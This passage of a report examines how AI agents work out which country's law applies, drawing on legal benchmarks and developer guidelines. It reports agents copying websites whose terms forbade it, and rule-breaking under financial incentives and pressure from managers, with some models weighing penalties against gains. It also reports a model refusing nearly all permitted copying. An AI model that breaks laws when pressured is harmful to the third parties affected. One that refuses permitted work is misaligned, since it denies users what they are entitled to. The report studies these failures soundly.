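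Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Some older models did worse, and GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent. It got every Wyoming case wrong but every South Dakota case right, so it would have scored 100 per cent on a test that used only South Dakota's courts. Apparently, it always chose the state where both friends lived.

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one correct answer, since it leaves courts some discretion. A judge who chose the law of the accident's location may have been using that discretion, in which case the real gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller. Some judges did make mistakes. Of the 17 who chose Nebraska law when both friends had lived in Kansas, nine relied on where the friends lived at the time of the trial, after Rodgers had moved. Others may have thought the cap unjust. The judges applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called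 for it in 46 per cent. Legal realists argue that judges sometimes depart from formal rules for good reasons, and Posner and Saran leave open whether the models' consistency makes them better or worse than human judges.

The experiment shows that a model can apply a choice-of-law rule to settled facts. The documents stated where the car crashed, where each friend lived and which court was hearing the case. The agent in the monitoring case would have to find out where people are, and it has no court whose rules it could apply.

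An agent would also have to check that its legal sources were up to date. Kansas's highest court struck down the damages cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment. GPT-5 still applied the cap because it was in the documents. This was correct for the exercise, but an agent handling a real claim with the same documents would get the damages wrong. Linna and Linna list this among the difficulties for AI in legal reasoning. A system must find the version of a law that was in force when the events happened, and new laws often take effect in stages.

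### When nobody names the country

People often ask about the law without naming a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models respond. They wrote 60 short prompts with no clue to the country, on subjects such as legal protections against discrimination. They gave the prompts to seven American and Chinese models in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. An annotator recorded the country assumed in each of the 2,520 answers.

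All seven models tended to assume a country that matched the language of the prompt. Without added instructions, American models assumed China in 43 per cent of their answers to Chinese prompts and almost none to English ones. They assumed the United States in 29 per cent of their answers to English prompts, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, the models hedged much less. Across all seven, 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts assumed American law, and 53.3 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law.

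The single-answer condition is probably the closest to an agent's work, because an agent either saves a post or doesn't, while a chatbot can describe the rules of three countries and let the user pick. A manager in Houston would write her request in English, which could lead the agent to consider only American law. But her request would probably contain more clues, such as the former employee's city, than Wang and Suresh's bare phrases, so their result may exaggerate the risk. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when it is missing, or state which country's rules it is assuming.

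### Keeping countries' laws apart

Once an agent knows which countries are involved, it has to avoid confusing their laws. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 legal issues that China, California and Germany treat in comparable but often different ways. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it.

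The test has three tasks. In the first, the question names one country or state, and the model must choose the correct conclusion. In the second, each option lists a conclusion for all three places, and the model must choose the correct combination. In the third, the model receives a pool of conclusions and must assign one to each place. The table shows how often four leading models got the whole answer right.

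| Model | One named place | Correct combination | Assigning conclusions to places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the rules and still attach them to the wrong legal system. The first two columns probably overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept a question only if three other AI models had agreed on its answer. The low scores in the last column are hard to interpret. When GPT-5.6 and Gemini failed, they usually got all three places wrong, which might reflect trouble with the format of the task as well as confusion about the law. Even when the question named the place, the models often cited the wrong provisions or left out some of the right ones.

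The first column is encouraging for the monitoring case. A recent model will probably know the main rules if someone tells it that German law applies. But the test doesn't cover privacy law, and it always names the places involved.

### Following a rule after finding it

An agent that has found the right law may still break it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models ordinary tasks at organisations in the European Union, in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection. Each task could be done lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers checked the models' actions against EU law. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 per cent of trials, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 per cent. Adding the relevant EU legislation to Gemini's instructions made almost no difference. The researchers discarded many trials because the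 model never used the tool it needed, and newer models may do better.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) is the closest test to the monitoring case. The researchers asked six agents to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid automated copying in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated visitors may access. When told only to copy the page, five of the agents almost never held back, and the sixth, Grok, held back on 11 per cent of the sites.

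Giving agents links to the rules didn't help much. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83 per cent of the time, but complied in only 14 per cent of cases. Agents that explained a violation usually pointed out that robots.txt allowed access and ignored the terms of service that forbade it. Pasting the full text of the rules into the instruction raised compliance above 70 per cent for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

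The pasted text may have helped here but not in the European test because a website's terms explicitly forbid copying. EU legislation is more general, so an agent has to recognise that a rule covers what it is about to do. German privacy law presents the same difficulty because the GDPR does not mention tracking a former employee's posts for six months.

An agent can refuse a request without having understood the law. When Imperial and colleagues told the agents to ignore the sites' rules, Claude refused to copy 99.7 per cent of the sites that forbade copying, but also 98.5 per cent of a further 269 that didn't. It seems to have reacted to the wording of the request rather than to the sites' rules. Human volunteers given the plain instruction were also cautious, declining to copy 49 per cent of the forbidden sites and 39 per cent of the permitted ones.

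*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that financial incentives and demands from managers caused large compliance failures across twelve models. Putting the rule in the model's standing instructions wasn't enough to prevent them. Specifying a penalty could backfire, because some models then weighed the penalty against the gain from breaking the rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues' AI henchman does.

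In all of these compliance tests, the researchers decided beforehand which rules applied. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) deliberately covers only American law. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) compares several legal systems and finds that models did well on some countries' laws but not consistently on all. But checking an app against a named law is easier than finding out which law applies. Kolt and colleagues call for tests of whether AI systems can determine the jurisdiction themselves.

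### Telling an agent where it is acting

Besides location data, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers give the agent a regularly updated database of each country's laws to search while working, and write rules about jurisdiction into its standing instructions. A database would help the agent avoid relying on outdated law, such as the Kansas cap. But the agent must know which country's laws matter before it can search the right part of the database, and the compliance tests suggest that it may not follow the laws it finds.

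Linna and Linna consider dividing the work among several AI agents, with one identifying the court, another the applicable law, and a third checking the result. They point out that each agent would still have to interpret terms such as "habitual residence", which courts apply with some discretion. If the former employee had moved to Germany only a month ago, or spent half of each year in Spain, the question might be just as hard for a second agent as for the first.

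Companies already let customers control where a model runs. In May 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's customers could restrict processing to the United States or allow it anywhere, and Google offered a choice of regions for many of its models. In the monitoring case, the firm could use such a setting to keep the agent off the server in Singapore, but the setting wouldn't show that the man the agent was tracking lived in Germany.

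Verified identities could show an agent whom it is dealing with and which state vouches for them. But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes such a system for China, explains that an identity verified there wouldn't automatically be valid in Europe. Countries would have to agree to recognise each other's systems, and no such agreements exist for AI agents. These agreements would do little for the former employee anyway, because he is using a social media account and has no agent to identify.

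If the agent tried to work out his location from clues in his posts, such as a photograph of a street in Hamburg or posting times that suggested a European time zone, it would be analysing his personal data to find out whether the law allowed it to collect that data. It would be better to ask the firm, which probably has his address and can at least say where it believes he lives. If the firm doesn't know, the agent could look for a country in his public profile and stop there until someone had settled which law applied.

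### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, required models to comply with applicable laws and noted that legality might depend on where the developer and the user were. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business that builds a product on its models, which is closer to a deployer. That version therefore included two of the candidate places but not the location of the people affected.

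The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec kept "Comply with applicable laws" among its platform rules, according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Platform rules take priority over instructions from businesses and users, so a firm in Texas can't tell the model to disregard the law. But the word "applicable" leaves open whether the model must follow German law.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives three goals for the document, one of which is to keep the company's "license to operate". That goal gives OpenAI more reason to care about the laws of countries that can punish it or shut it out than about those of a small state where it has no staff and few customers. But OpenAI adds that the goals are not direct instructions to its models, so a model shouldn't choose between countries' laws by asking which government could hurt OpenAI most.

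Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, lists many values for Claude to weigh, including the rule of law, legitimate authority, privacy and freedom from undue surveillance. It also prohibits Claude from helping businesses take clearly illegal actions against their own users, such as unauthorised data collection. The former employee isn't a user of the firm's agent, so this protection doesn't cover him. His privacy is one of the values Claude should weigh, but the constitution has no rule for choosing between German and Texan law.

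One objection to this approach is that the constitution's ideals are implicitly universal. Privacy and access to information matter almost everywhere, but countries balance them differently, and their legislatures have the authority to decide how. If Claude struck the same balance in every country, a Californian company's view could override the decisions of the German and Texan legislatures.

Claude's constitution partly addresses the problem by asking Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions would have reason to welcome, to avoid flattening the world's diversity, and to respect existing institutions. This gives Claude a reason to respect the decisions of both legislatures, but no reason to prefer one over the other.
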